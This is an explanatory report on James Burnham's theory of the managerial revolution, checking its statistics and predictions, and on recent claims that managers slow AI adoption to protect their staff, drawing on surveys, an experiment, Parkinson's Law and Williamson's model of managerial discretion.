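# James Burnham's managerial revolution and whether managers resist technology that would cut their staff

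## Burnham's argument that managers would become the ruling class

The managerial revolution is the theory that, in industrial societies, the people who run large organisations are replacing the people who own them as the ruling class. The American philosopher James Burnham named the theory and gave it its best-known form in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He wrote while Germany dominated continental Europe and before the United States entered the Second World War. He expected the state to take over large-scale industry everywhere within a few decades, with managers in charge of the state. Some writers now use Burnham to explain why companies and governments adopt artificial intelligence (AI) slowly, reasoning that managers will hold back anything that shrinks their staff. Others use him to predict that AI will end managers' power. Both groups rely on a book whose argument is odder, and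 in places much narrower, than its reputation suggests.

James Burnham (1905–1987) taught philosophy at New York University and in the 1930s was a leading American follower of Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik. He broke with Trotsky in 1940, published *The Managerial Revolution* the next year, and moved to the right after the war, becoming an editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*. The book kept a good deal of Marxism. Burnham still thought that capitalism was finished and that a class rules by controlling the "instruments of production" (factories, mines, railways, farmland), but he no longer believed that the workers would take over. He argued that the merchants and bankers who displaced the feudal lords had first spent centuries gaining control of trade and production, while the lords still held the state. In his view managers already had a comparable base and workers did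 not, since trade unions only bargain with the people who control the factories.

### Owners who do not control

Burnham built on a well-known finding that ownership and control had become separate in the largest American companies. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means reported it in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, notes that Means produced the book's statistics. Means had already explained the mechanism in an article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (1931).

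Means's clearest case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest stockholder, a savings association of the railroad's own employees, held 0.34% of the shares. The twenty largest holders had 2.7% between them, and no director or officer owned as much as 0.1%. A small shareholder in such a company could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote too small to affect the result, or sign a proxy form giving the vote to a committee picked by the existing management. Management could therefore choose the directors who would keep it in place, and Means called the result "a self-perpetuating body". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

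Burnham thought Berle and Means's claim that ownership had separated from control was important but badly put. He argued that owning something means controlling it. A man who cannot keep strangers out of a house does not own it in any sense that matters, even if his name is on the deed. If shareholders had lost control of the great companies, they had lost ownership too, and someone else was acquiring it. Burnham also thought Berle and Means had been careless about who was acquiring it.

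### The imaginary car company

To sort this out Burnham described an imaginary car manufacturer and divided the people with a stake in running it into four groups.

The managers are the operating executives, production managers, plant superintendents and their associates. They organise materials, machines and labour to make cars. The finance-executives guide the company towards a profit by setting prices and quantities, bargaining over wages and raw materials, and arranging loans. They were usually the highest-ranking and best-paid officials of an American company, and most people would call them managers too. The finance-capitalists are the bankers and large investors who in practice appoint the directors. They have interests in many companies, so they might merge the car firm with another to float a share issue, or reduce its profits for tax reasons. The last group is the stockholders,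 most of whom only receive dividends.

Burnham separated the groups by asking which of them are physically necessary to make cars. The price of a car and the interest rate on the company's loans don't change the car itself. Production requires the managers. It also requires some of the finance-executives' work, because someone has to decide how many cars to make and of what kind, but managers could take that over. The finance-capitalists and the stockholders could disappear and production would continue. Burnham believed that this had almost entirely happened in Soviet industry, and that it was the normal arrangement in state enterprises everywhere, including American ones.

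Burnham therefore uses "manager" narrowly. He excludes chief executives who spend their time on prices and financing. He also excludes engineers and scientists, whom he regarded as highly skilled workers; he thought the economist Thorstein Veblen had confused their work with the work of coordination. But he includes government administrators, commissioners and bureau heads, who do the same job as managers in business, and the whole hierarchy of lesser managers below the top. In ordinary speech, a manager is anyone who supervises staff, from a first-line supervisor to a chief executive, so a sales director is a manager in the ordinary sense but not in Burnham's. This report uses Burnham's meaning when discussing his theory and the ordinary meaning everywhere else.

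The line between the managers and the finance-executives is less clear than the example suggests. Burnham conceded that one person could do both jobs, and cited the Henry Ford of some years earlier as a late case of someone who filled all four roles. He thought the activities were easy to tell apart even then, but many decisions involve both. Replacing thirty workers with a machine, for example, affects both how the plant runs and its finances, so the plant superintendent and the finance-executive will both expect a say.

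### What makes a class a ruling class

Burnham defined a ruling class as a group that has more control than others over access to the instruments of production and receives preferential treatment in the distribution of what those instruments produce. He considered the power to hire and fire central to control over access. The definition does not depend on the form of government or the legal form of property, so an observer can apply it to any society by looking at who has this control and preferential treatment. Feudal lords qualified through their control of land, and capitalists through their control of industry and finance. In a classless society, no group would qualify.

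Burnham wrote that the easiest evidence of who rules is usually who gets the most income. But he held that access is decisive and that income follows it, perhaps after a delay. He needed the delay because the managers failed his test when he applied it to the United States of 1941. The great capitalist families still had the largest incomes and could still get rid of a rebellious manager, and Burnham said they remained the ruling class. But he argued that they were giving up control. They had moved from running factories to running banks, and many had then turned to yachts, casinos, country estates and charities, while other people took over the daily decisions. He compared them with the Merovingian kings of early medieval France, who kept the title and trappings of kings for generations while their chief servants, the Mayors of the Palace, ran the administration, until one of the Mayors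 took the crown.

The analogy is vivid, but Burnham relies on it too heavily. If owners still earned more than managers, that would normally count against the claim that managers were taking over. Burnham treated the gap as a temporary imbalance that history would correct, so his theory could be tested only by events after 1941.

### How managers would keep control

Burnham's account of how managers would stay in power starts from the technical need for coordination. Modern production is so finely divided that a factory can run without its owner present but not without the people who coordinate the work. Any single manager can be replaced, but only by another manager, so the class outlasts its members. Burnham argued that this held even under the Soviet and German regimes. He admitted that their secret police could send a factory director to a concentration camp, but said that another director,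 rather than a policeman, then took over the factory.

The second step in Burnham's argument is state ownership of industry, because capitalists can dismiss even managers who are indispensable. Once the state owns industry, no individual holds property rights in it, and whoever controls the state controls everything it owns. Managers would hold the directing posts, and the state would be their "property", as Burnham put it. Their privileges would come with the post, as salary or as cars, houses and better food. He took this method of payment from Soviet practice. The Soviet government bought food from the peasants at one fixed price, sold it to consumers at a much higher one, and could direct part of the difference to the people in charge.

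Burnham saw an early form of managerial rule in Roosevelt's New Deal. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Labor Relations Board now wrote most of the rules that Congress used to write, and the federal bureaucracy had doubled in ten years to more than a million people. Unlike private firms, these agencies did not need to make a profit, but their active heads had much the same training and habits as managers in industry. Burnham argued that under a fully developed managerial system, managers and bureaucrats would have "coalesced", so there would be little point in asking which of them ruled.

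The last step in Burnham's argument concerns recruitment. Managers cannot leave their positions to their children as capitalists can leave a factory, because managers' rights belong to the post. Burnham argued that a ruling class of managers would hold wealth, privilege and "command of educational facilities", and could use them to decide, within limits, who joined. He compared managers with priesthoods that had ruled some earlier societies and, like Means, with the College of Cardinals. Means was describing the proxy form, a device inside one company that anyone could check against the list of shareholders. Burnham was describing schooling and appointments across a whole society, and for this step he offered the analogies but no figures on who became a manager or whose children did.

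Burnham's theory did not require managers to conspire. He wrote that the early capitalists never held meetings and resolved to overthrow feudalism, and that managers had never met to plan a bid for power either. He described a change in the way society was organised as a "struggle for power" because the metaphor was familiar and picturesque. Whether managers consciously wanted to rule was "not really at issue", he wrote, and many of them, perhaps most, did not even favour state ownership. He did assert, as a historical law without known exceptions, that every sizeable social group tries to improve its relative power and privilege. But he added that what people intend often has little to do with what their actions bring about. A claim that managers knowingly obstruct something therefore needs evidence of intent from a source other than Burnham.

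Burnham described the manager of a private company as having a lot of daily control but little protection. "The manager is never secure," he wrote, because someone with ownership rights can always fire him. The market constrains his production plans, and the biggest rewards go to other people. Burnham thought state ownership was apparently the only arrangement under which managers could consolidate their rule. The self-renewing class in his theory therefore runs a state-owned economy.

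The police example shows how fragile Burnham's reasoning could be. In his own illustration, the owner of a house is the person who can keep others out. By that standard, if the secret police can remove any director at any time, the people who command the police have a stronger claim to own the factory than the director does. Burnham replied that such removals were not very frequent and that soldiers and police ordinarily backed the managers' decisions. That may be true, but the threat of removal can control how directors behave even if it is seldom carried out.

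### The 65% that was really 44%

Burnham gave one statistic to show how far managers had already displaced owners. He wrote that Berle and Means had found 65% of the 200 largest companies, holding 80% of the group's assets, to be "management-controlled". Means's published breakdown covers the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929.

| Kind of control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
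|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Majority ownership | 5% | 2% |
| Private ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | 1% | negligible |

Means's article gives the figures of 65% and 80% as totals for companies under management control or a "legal device", but Burnham attributed them entirely to management control. A legal device lets someone with a small investment keep control of a company, for example through holding companies stacked on one another, a voting trust or shares without votes. The Van Sweringen brothers of Cleveland held a group of railroads through a stack of holding companies. They correspond to the finance-capitalists in the imaginary car company, who Burnham said were losing control, yet he had counted firms like theirs as evidence that managers were gaining it.

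The 44% figure is uncertain. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and said that many of the classifications were only "careful guesses". *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, Cheffins's legal history of the idea, puts the 1932 book's count at 88 management-controlled companies out of 200. Only 21 of the 88 were classified that way on direct evidence that nobody held a large block of shares. For most of the rest, Berle and Means either presumed that management was in control because they could not identify anyone else who was, or traced control to another company that was itself controlled by its management. The separation of ownership from control had also gone least far in manufacturing and other industrial companies, where Burnham set his example.

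The Temporary National Economic Committee, a better-equipped inquiry, reported the year before Burnham's book came out. Congress and President Roosevelt had set it up to study the concentration of economic power, and it could compel companies to disclose their twenty largest stockholders. According to Cheffins, it found that just 61 of the 200 largest non-financial companies had no controlling owner or group of owners. Families controlled 77, other corporations controlled 56, and families and corporations jointly controlled the remaining 6. The controlling group usually held less than half of the shares, but enough to control the company.

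Burnham himself also pointed out that by "management" Berle and Means mostly meant a company's top officials, who were mostly finance-executives. So even a perfect count of management-controlled companies would have shown nothing about plant superintendents. Burnham still called the study "indirectly a powerful confirmation" of his theory, which seems generous. Berle and Means were also describing a problem inside private companies, whereas Burnham forecast the end of private companies.

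The shift of control from owners to managers was at least real, and it took hold after 1945, as wealthy families sold their holdings to pay taxes and growing firms issued new shares. A study of business leaders cited by Cheffins found that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of their company's voting stock. In 1959 Berle called management control the norm in American industry, and few disagreed.

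### Orwell and the record of the predictions

Burnham dated the start of the transition to 1914 and expected it to take about fifty years, perhaps less. On that schedule, state ownership would replace private ownership of major industry throughout the world by the mid-1960s. He thought capitalism could no longer cure mass unemployment or find uses for savings. He predicted that Germany, Japan and the United States would form the cores of three "super-states" that would fight over the rest of the planet, and that Russia would split in two. Small sovereign nations would survive in name at most, and any attempt to divide Europe up again would collapse within twenty months. He thought the American presidential election of 1940 might well be the last regular one, or the second to last.

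Nearly all of these predictions were wrong. Germany and Japan lost the war, the states of Western Europe regained their independence, and the capitalist countries went on to two decades of high employment under private ownership. The Soviet Union, the great power that had gone furthest towards state ownership, broke apart in 1991. Burnham did foresee that the British Empire would end and that the United States would take over much of its influence. He also saw that government agencies would continue to write a growing share of the rules.

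In May 1946 the English novelist George Orwell reviewed Burnham's forecasts in an essay called *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. Burnham had wrongly predicted that Germany was bound to win, that it would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain, and that the Soviet Union was bound to lose. Orwell thought Burnham made these errors because he admired power, and so at each moment predicted that whoever was winning would keep winning. Burnham saw the future in Germany while it was ahead, and by 1944 he was writing in awe of Stalin. Orwell also rejected the assumption behind Burnham's "historical laws" that politics is essentially the same in every age. He accepted that industrial and financial power was becoming more concentrated and that the general drift was towards oligarchy, meaning rule by a few, but he disagreed that the drift could not stop. He predicted that the Soviet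 system would destroy itself if it did not change.

Orwell was a little unfair on details. Burnham called a German victory likely, but he put more weight on the claim that the unification of Europe was irreversible whoever won, which was equally mistaken. Orwell's summary also had business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers all "lumped together" as managers, though Burnham had spent a chapter explaining why most executives and technicians didn't count. But Orwell's charge of extrapolation is fair. Burnham saw that the planned economies of 1940 had full employment and were winning battles, and he assumed that these trends would continue.

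The survival of private ownership matters more to Burnham's theory of managers than his military forecasts do, because his whole account of how managers renew their control depends on a state that owns industry. A defender's one decent reply is that managerial society may have arrived through regulation. Burnham said repeatedly that control counts for more than formal title, and governments now regulate private business far more closely than they did in 1941. But regulation has not merged the people who run companies with the people who run agencies. The two groups often work against each other, and shareholders still collect the profits that Burnham expected to vanish.

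### Who controls large companies now

By the 1970s most scholars took it for granted that managers ran the big corporations. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin challenged that consensus in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1974, arguing that researchers had assumed the separation of ownership and control more than they had shown it. A family can hold its shares through trusts, holding companies, foundations and banks, and several related families can act together, so a list of registered stockholders may make concentrated ownership look scattered. Finding out who controls a company therefore requires tracing kinship and banking ties. Zeitlin added that even a manager with no owner above him has to pursue profit to keep his company and his position.

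The 1940 inquiry lends Zeitlin some support. Only about half of the large individual holdings it found were owned outright, and the rest were held through trusts, estates and family holding companies. The post-war figures do not really refute his argument, since chief executives can own very little of their companies while someone else owns a lot. Still, Zeitlin had mainly established that the question was open. Hidden family control is slow to trace, and suspecting it in a particular company does not prove that it exists.

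Three developments have since changed managers' position, though not all in the same direction. The first was the rise of takeovers. Means had already recorded a few revolts in the 1920s, including one in which a group of shareholders ousted the managers of the Childs restaurant chain after they had, according to their critics, tried to turn the customers into vegetarians. In the 1980s, removing managers became a business. A bidder offered shareholders more than the market price, bought control, and often dismissed the company's managers. Scattered ownership had freed managers from a dominant owner, but it also let an outsider buy a majority share by share. Managers responded with legal defences, and many state legislatures passed laws that strengthened those defences. Economists later used these laws to study how managers behave when the threat of takeover is lower.

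Institutional investors are the second. Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions now hold most of the shares in American public companies, and a handful of them acting together could pressure almost any board. Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, two scholars of corporate law, concluded in 2013 that the old premise of dispersed ownership was wrong. Cheffins disagrees, at least about the consequences. He argues that most institutions stay passive most of the time, and that the fast-growing index funds, which hold shares only to match a market index at low cost, have even less reason to intervene. His view seems to describe an ordinary year better. In a bad year, though, a dissatisfied investor can call a few large shareholders for support, a threat that executives in 1950 did not face.

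The third development, and the one that would have surprised Burnham most, is that founders now control some of the largest companies in the world. He maintained that newcomers could no longer build great capitalist fortunes, and cited a list of America's sixty richest families that only one newcomer had joined since the First World War. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Means had found similar vote-weighted stock at two utilities in 1929 and classed it under "legal device", a category that Burnham merged into management control. A manager at a founder-controlled company works for an owner who can overrule him, much as Henry Ford's superintendents did.

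Burnham's starting observation still holds. In any large organisation, people other than the owners coordinate the work, know how it is done, and decide from day to day whom and what it needs. This gives them managerial control, the power to decide how resources are used regardless of who legally owns them, in ministries as well as factories. But managers have not become the ruling class he predicted. Owners kept their property, most of the profits and the right to dismiss managers, so managers remain roughly where Burnham placed them under capitalism, with daily influence but no job security. In that position, they might protect every job beneath them, or they might cut jobs quickly to satisfy whoever can fire them. Burnham's theory gives no way of telling which, because his test of a ruling class is based on control and income, not on the number of people who work under a manager.

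## From Burnham to AI: what he wrote about machines and what is now claimed

Burnham wrote that he expected managers to use the inventions that capitalism could not, which is nearly the opposite of the view people now attribute to him.

### Inventions on the shelf

Burnham listed nine signs that capitalism was close to its end, and the eighth was that it could no longer use its own technology. He wrote that hundreds of inventions "sit on the shelf", though they could greatly cut the hours of work needed to make goods. He thought the best available methods in farming, building and coal mining made the usual ones look like the Stone Age.

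A labour-saving technology is a machine, program or method that gives the same output for fewer hours of work. Burnham blamed the profit system for the shelving of such inventions. He believed that capitalism already had more unemployed people than it could support, and that using the inventions would "smash up the capitalist structure", partly through unemployment and partly because a sudden new method can ruin the market for firms that rely on the old one. He added that if the capitalists would not use these resources, someone else would.

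Burnham thought an economy run by managers would be "in a better position" to adopt inventions because it did not have to make a profit. He also expected the state to abolish mass unemployment, the main danger he saw in labour-saving machines, by assigning people to jobs. His example was Nazi Germany, which had made up for a shortage of raw materials partly with newly invented substitutes, and had built more and better weapons than Britain and France.

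There isn't much doubt about what Burnham believed, but his evidence was thin. He named none of the shelved inventions, and a country preparing for war will take up new weapons under almost any economic system. American farms and coal mines later mechanised under private ownership, while Soviet civilian industry became known for adopting new methods slowly.

Burnham also thought that technology had made managers important. A century earlier, he wrote, a general mechanic needed years of training, whereas a worker could now take a full place on an assembly line after a couple of weeks. As jobs became simpler, they became harder to coordinate, which made management "more crucial to the whole process of production". A manager who believed this would have little to fear from a machine that replaces a worker. But the argument depends on people doing the coordinating. If AI can do it, the same reasoning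 implies that managers would lose their power.

### What a theory of resistance can borrow from him

Two passages in the book lend some support to the suspicion that managers obstruct technology. One is Burnham's supposed law that every sizeable group tries to improve its power and privilege. If managers owe their power to the size of their staff, the law implies that they will defend that staff. In the other, Burnham writes that running a plant in a way that suits one group often harms another. For example, managers may want to expand production when the owners would rather contract it.

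But power in Burnham's sense is control over production, which a manager can have with ten subordinates or ten thousand. He gave "maximum industrial efficiency" as an example of something the people in control of a company might want at the shareholders' expense. His managers want to improve how industry runs, and he complained on their behalf that private ownership prevented them from coordinating its different branches efficiently.

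In the other passage, Burnham thought a managerial society would escape the slumps of capitalism but would have crises of its own. Some would come from "breakdowns in bureaucratized administration" when officials had to deal with changes such as a sudden move from peace to war or "abrupt technological changes". This fairly anticipates a government department struggling with AI. But Burnham was describing officials who cannot keep up with a change, even though they might want it very much.

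### Writers who expect AI to displace managers

Burnham was falling into obscurity when he died in 1987. Mahoney observes in *Flawed Prophet* that his work has since become prominent again on the American right, especially among some of Donald Trump's most ardent supporters. Several writers have used his theory in debates about AI, and some of them predict that AI will take power away from managers, which is different from claiming that managers are holding AI back.

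In *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, the American writer Aaron Renn thinks rule by managers was inescapable for as long as large organisations existed. Before about 1835, he writes, only a handful of organisations employed more than 100 people. The railways, oil companies and steelworks that came later could not run without managers, and big cities and big government followed. Renn cites Sam Francis, one of the fiercest critics of managerial rule, who concluded that the only plausible replacement for America's "soft" managerial regime was a "hard" one, which Renn describes as fascism or something like it.

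Renn believes AI offers the first way out. It could replace many managers by taking over basic administration. It could also "Uberize" the rest. An Uber driver takes instructions from an algorithm rather than a boss, and senior executives might one day direct their remaining managers the same way. Power would then move to the top of each organisation, and in Washington to the president, who would have less trouble with career officials trying to "sabotage or subvert" his agenda.

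Renn is not sure that anyone should welcome this. Large investors own many rental houses in Atlanta, and he mentions tenants there who could not find out who their landlord was because they dealt only with contractors and software. He thinks the most likely bad outcome of AI is that it gives too much power to dictators or a small oligarchy. He doesn't want to suppress the technology, and he says that he is describing a possible future.

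Renn does not claim that managers are obstructing AI. His remark about sabotage concerns presidents' policies in general. But his forecast leaves open whether managers would obstruct it, since in most organisations a manager would have to install the systems that replace managers. One of his readers commented that the managerial class would be implementing AI and "cannot wait to do so".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws a more optimistic lesson from Burnham. In StationLM's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a podcast interview transcript, he divides the history of capitalism into two phases. In the first, "bourgeois" capitalism, founders put their names on their companies and ran them personally. This limited how large a company could grow, because even Henry Ford could direct only so many people. In the second, professional managers let companies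 grow larger but made them less inventive. Andreessen suggests that AI allows "a third model", in which a founder supplies the ideas and AI does the managerial work. He points out that AI is very good at filling in forms and writing reports.

He had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that venture capital exists to restore pockets of bourgeois capitalism in a mostly managerial system.

This is a loose reading of Burnham, who thought managers would end capitalism and never described them as its second phase. Andreessen's typical manager is a business-school generalist who might run a hospital company and then a bank. Burnham would have called most such people finance-executives. The difference affects the forecast because Burnham thought managers were indispensable for coordinating production. A founder who wanted to do without them would need AI that can coordinate production as well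 as do paperwork.

Andreessen also stands to profit if his forecast is right, though that does not make it wrong. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs founders against established companies and has invested in several AI developers. a16z's page for the interview (2026) carries a long notice about the firm's investments.

He does expect AI to spread slowly, and he lists the obstacles. California requires 900 hours of training before someone can work as a hairdresser. American dockworkers, of whom he says about 25,000 work on the docks, went on strike and won a promise of no further automation. Federal employees have both civil service protection and unions, and public schools are a government monopoly whose teachers he believes will never accept AI. None of these examples involves a manager protecting a large staff, and in his account of the docks, as given in StationLM's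 transcript, the workers stopped the automation and the employers gave in.

Other writers expect AI to displace different people. The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*, an essay from the left, argues that decision-making algorithms remove the need for executives and boards of directors. The Spectator Australia's *AI is coming for the lanyard class* (2026) predicts losses for back offices, human resources departments and officials, and gains for nurses, police officers and other frontline workers. Its author suspects that politicians will not welcome the change, but this is only a hint of resistance. Renn thinks top executives will inherit the managers' power, while *Automate the C-Suite* claims AI can replace those executives, and the two can hardly both be right about the same company.

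### Managers who like the machines

Some of Burnham's readers think managers will embrace AI. American Affairs' *A Feature Not a Bug* reviews *Fatal Abstraction*, a book by Darryl Campbell, who worked at Amazon and Uber. Campbell complains that managers push out software too fast. One of his cases is Uber's self-driving car programme, where managers cut staff while hurrying the technology along. The company halved the number of people it required to monitor the cars' sensors, and some months later one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

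Campbell attributes such episodes to an obsession with profit and hopes to free software from managers. The reviewer thinks he has missed how closely software and management are linked. The historian James Beniger argued that in the nineteenth century railways and factories began to move faster than anyone could keep track of. Businesses responded by adopting typewriters and punch-card machines and adding layers of managers to use them. The reviewer sees software as the latest stage of this process, and says managers like it because it lets them record, compare and control more of what goes on.

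The Upheaval's *Managerial Bureaucracy's Threat to Democracy and Humanity* (2025), the text of a speech given in Ottawa, combines this view with its apparent opposite. The speaker argues that managers "will multiply without end" if nobody stops them, because larger, more complex and less efficient organisations need more managers. But he describes AI as "the ultimate manager" and says that some of the elite openly want it to rule. He doesn't explain why people who want more managers would welcome a machine that does their job. Perhaps the people at the top would gain control while those in the middle lost their posts. In that case managers do not share a single interest, and anyone with a theory about "the managers" needs to specify which ones they mean.

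### Writers who say managers are slowing AI

The bluntest accusation is in *Are Humans the Greatest Bottleneck to AI Progress?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It argues that executives can order a company to adopt AI, but middle managers control what happens next. They know the details of the work and can "delay, or quietly sabotage" a project. The paper calls this "strategic self-preservation" and draws on public choice rather than Burnham. Public choice is a branch of economics that assumes politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do.

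The article gives no example of a manager sabotaging anything. Its historical parallels are the Luddites who smashed textile machines, typesetters who opposed word processors, and taxi drivers who fought ride-sharing apps, none of whom were managers. The author also blames the 140,000 in-house lawyers at American companies, and reports that nearly half of executives in recent surveys named compliance as their main barrier. The article ends by advising senior leaders to give middle managers clearer guidance, which would help a confused manager but presumably wouldn't stop one who was deliberately sabotaging the technology.

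Consultants have spread a milder version of the claim. SecureWorld's *Frozen in the Middle* cites reports by McKinsey, Deloitte and Boston Consulting that all identify middle management as a barrier to AI, but managers can be a barrier without intending to resist. Feon Ang (2025), in *The way to get middle managers to embrace AI?*, writes that junior workers experiment freely and executives see the strategic value, while middle managers "often struggle to bridge the gap". She recommends investing in people before technology. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* attributes the problem to overwork, based on a small sample of 18 interviews at two consulting firms. To an executive, a manager who is protecting his department looks much like one who has no time, because the project is late in both cases.

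Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School have set out more carefully what a manager might lose, in a February 2026 working paper on technologies that help the organisation but weaken the person who has to approve them. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, lists three kinds of loss. In "role compression", a manager who used to decide now only monitors. In "control shift", decisions move to an analytics team or an algorithm. "Span erosion" is the loss of influence over people, budgets or processes. The examples are hypothetical, such as a procurement manager who might delay a tool that reduces costs because it centralises decisions he used to make. Narayandas and Zhang explain why managers might resist but do not measure how often they do.

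Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with an experiment in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. They believe that managers can "reshape, slow down, or stall" AI even when executives want it. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One gave evidence that AI raises productivity, another gave evidence that it replaces workers, and the third, a neutral comparison, described the main AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI, hiring and layoffs.

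The video about productivity made no clear difference on average. The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI, as the theory of resistance predicts. The drop was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which put about two-thirds of these managers below the neutral group's average.

But the same video also reduced their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. A manager who simply wanted a large department would be expected to turn against AI but keep the staff. These managers pulled back on both, and the effect was strongest among those who had been expecting to hire. Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the status quo, but caution would explain it equally well.

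The managers also stated only their intentions, minutes after watching a video, and nobody checked what they did next. Before the video, over 70% felt positive about AI, about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace labour. They came from an online panel whose members are more at ease with technology than most people, but the typical manager in this sample already used AI and did not see it as a threat to the team.

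### Two meanings of "their own headcount"

People who say that managers protect "their own headcount" may mean either the number of people who report to a manager, directly or through others, or the number of managers in the organisation. AI can affect these two numbers very differently.

The head of a call centre might have ten team leaders, each with twelve agents, for a total staff of 130. If AI starts answering half the calls, the centre needs only 60 agents and perhaps five team leaders, and the head's staff falls to 65. If AI instead draws up the rotas, checks the quality of calls and writes the reports, while people still answer the phone, five team leaders can supervise 24 agents each. The head then has 125 staff, and each remaining team leader has twice as many as before, but the number of managers, including the head, falls from eleven to six.

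The head has a reason to resist the first system but hardly any to resist the second. A team leader who expects to keep their job might even campaign for the second, while one who expects to be cut will find problems with it. When companies have recently cut layers of management, more senior managers have usually made the decision.

Renn and the speaker in Ottawa discuss managers' own ranks, while Merritt and colleagues asked about staffing among the people under a manager. AEI's author combines these concerns in a sentence about threats to managers' "relevance, teams, and careers". Two of the losses that Narayandas and Zhang describe, role compression and control shift, can happen without anyone leaving, so a manager can have a selfish reason to resist AI that is unrelated to headcount.

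### The claim in four steps

The claim that managers slow AI down to protect their headcount is really a chain of four claims:

1. Managers gain from staff. A larger staff, or a larger number of fellow managers, brings them pay, status or security that AI would reduce. This fails if their superiors reward them for cutting jobs, or if AI lets them do more with the same people.
2. They can hold up a technology. This fails if executives can impose it over their heads, or if employees start using it without asking.
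3. They do so for that reason. This fails if the delay comes from legal risk, overwork or software that does not suit the job, and would have happened even if no manager cared about headcount.
4. The effect is large enough to slow adoption across a company, a government or an economy. This fails if few managers obstruct, or if other obstacles would have held AI up for just as long.

The whole claim requires all four steps to be true. Someone who considers each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, should consider all four together about 41% likely. "Headcount" must also mean the same thing in every step. For example, evidence that managers are paid more for larger departments does not show that they will defend other managers' jobs.

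## Why a manager may gain from a larger staff

The best-known account of why officials want more staff is a satire that Parkinson (1955), a British naval historian, wrote in *The Economist*. He observed that paperwork can take up any amount of time, and concluded that the number of officials in a department is unrelated to the amount of work. He called this Parkinson's Law.

He imagined a civil servant, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, but he would lose his pension. He could share the work with a colleague, who would then become a rival for the next promotion. So he asks for two juniors, because a single assistant would soon look like his equal, while two keep each other in order. One of them later complains of overwork too, and eventually each has two assistants of his own. Seven people now do what A once did alone, mostly by drafting, amending and passing round the same letter.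 A works later than ever, but his promotion is "practically certain".

Parkinson wrote that an official "wants to multiply subordinates, not rivals". Such an official might welcome a machine that could do a rival department head's job. Even taken at face value, then, Parkinson's Law explains only why a manager would defend his own staff, not why managers would defend one another's posts.

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. He considered whether more officials were needed because aircraft and submarines had made the navy more complicated to run, but the dockyard officials, who dealt with the equipment, had increased by only 40%, about half as fast as the Admiralty officials in Whitehall.

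The staff figures are serious, but Parkinson's use of them is not. He claimed that the number of officials would have grown at the same rate if there had been no sailors at all. His formula for a department's growth adds years of service to a quantity made up of staff and hours, so its units do not match. He also claimed that growth will "invariably" be between 5.17% and 6.56% a year. He got 5.6% for the Admiralty by dividing the total rise by fourteen years. As compound growth, the same rise is about 4.2% a year, which is outside his range.

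Two departments chosen by a humorist are too little evidence for a general law, though some readers have taken this one literally. An essay in American Heritage maintains that it can be "treated scientifically" and applies equally to hospitals, unions and dioceses. The joke does contain a plausible mechanism: an official's prospects improve with the number of people below him, and nobody above him can easily tell whether he needs them.

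### Williamson's model of the firm

The American economist Oliver Williamson built a similar motive into a mathematical model of the firm in 1963. Mujoo (2020), in *Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, sets out the equations. The firm's actual profit π is its revenue R minus its production costs C and its spending on staff S:

π = R − C − S

The managers also take perquisites M, such as lavish offices and company cars, so the profit they report is π − M. Shareholders insist on a minimum profit π₀ after tax T. If the managers report less than π₀ + T, they risk dismissal or a takeover. Anything above that minimum is theirs to invest as they please:

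I = π − M − π₀ − T

An owner would want the largest possible profit. Williamson's managers instead maximise their own satisfaction, or utility, which depends on staff spending, perquisites and this discretionary money:

U = f(S, M, I)

To see why this leads to overstaffing, leave out the perquisites and treat tax as a fixed sum. The first people a firm hires add more to revenue than they cost, but each further hire adds less. An owner stops hiring when the last dollar spent on staff brings in exactly one dollar. At that point a little more staff costs almost nothing in profit, and a manager who likes having staff will carry on. The manager stops where

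dπ/dS = −(U_S / U_I)

Here U_S is what another dollar of staff spending is worth to the manager, and U_I is what another dollar of discretionary money is worth. If both are positive, the right-hand side is negative, so the manager spends more on staff than would maximize profit. If U_S is zero, the manager hires as many people as an owner would.

For example, if a clerk costs $60,000 a year, the owner stops hiring when the last clerk brings in $60,000. A manager who would give up $10,000 of discretionary money to have one more clerk keeps hiring until the last one brings in only $50,000. Williamson used the term "expense preference" for this liking for spending more on staff and comforts than profit requires.

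Williamson assumed that managers value staff, and his model shows what follows if they do. Mujoo explains that Williamson put staff and managers' salaries into a single term because he took a manager's pay, power and status to rise with the number of subordinates, though the model itself provides no evidence for that link.

In the model, managers can afford surplus staff in a good year, when the firm earns far more than the minimum profit shareholders insist on, but not in a bad year. Williamson argued elsewhere that occasional adversity may force a firm into fundamental cost cuts that it would not otherwise make. A manager who turned down a labour-saving machine during a boom might therefore buy it in the next recession.

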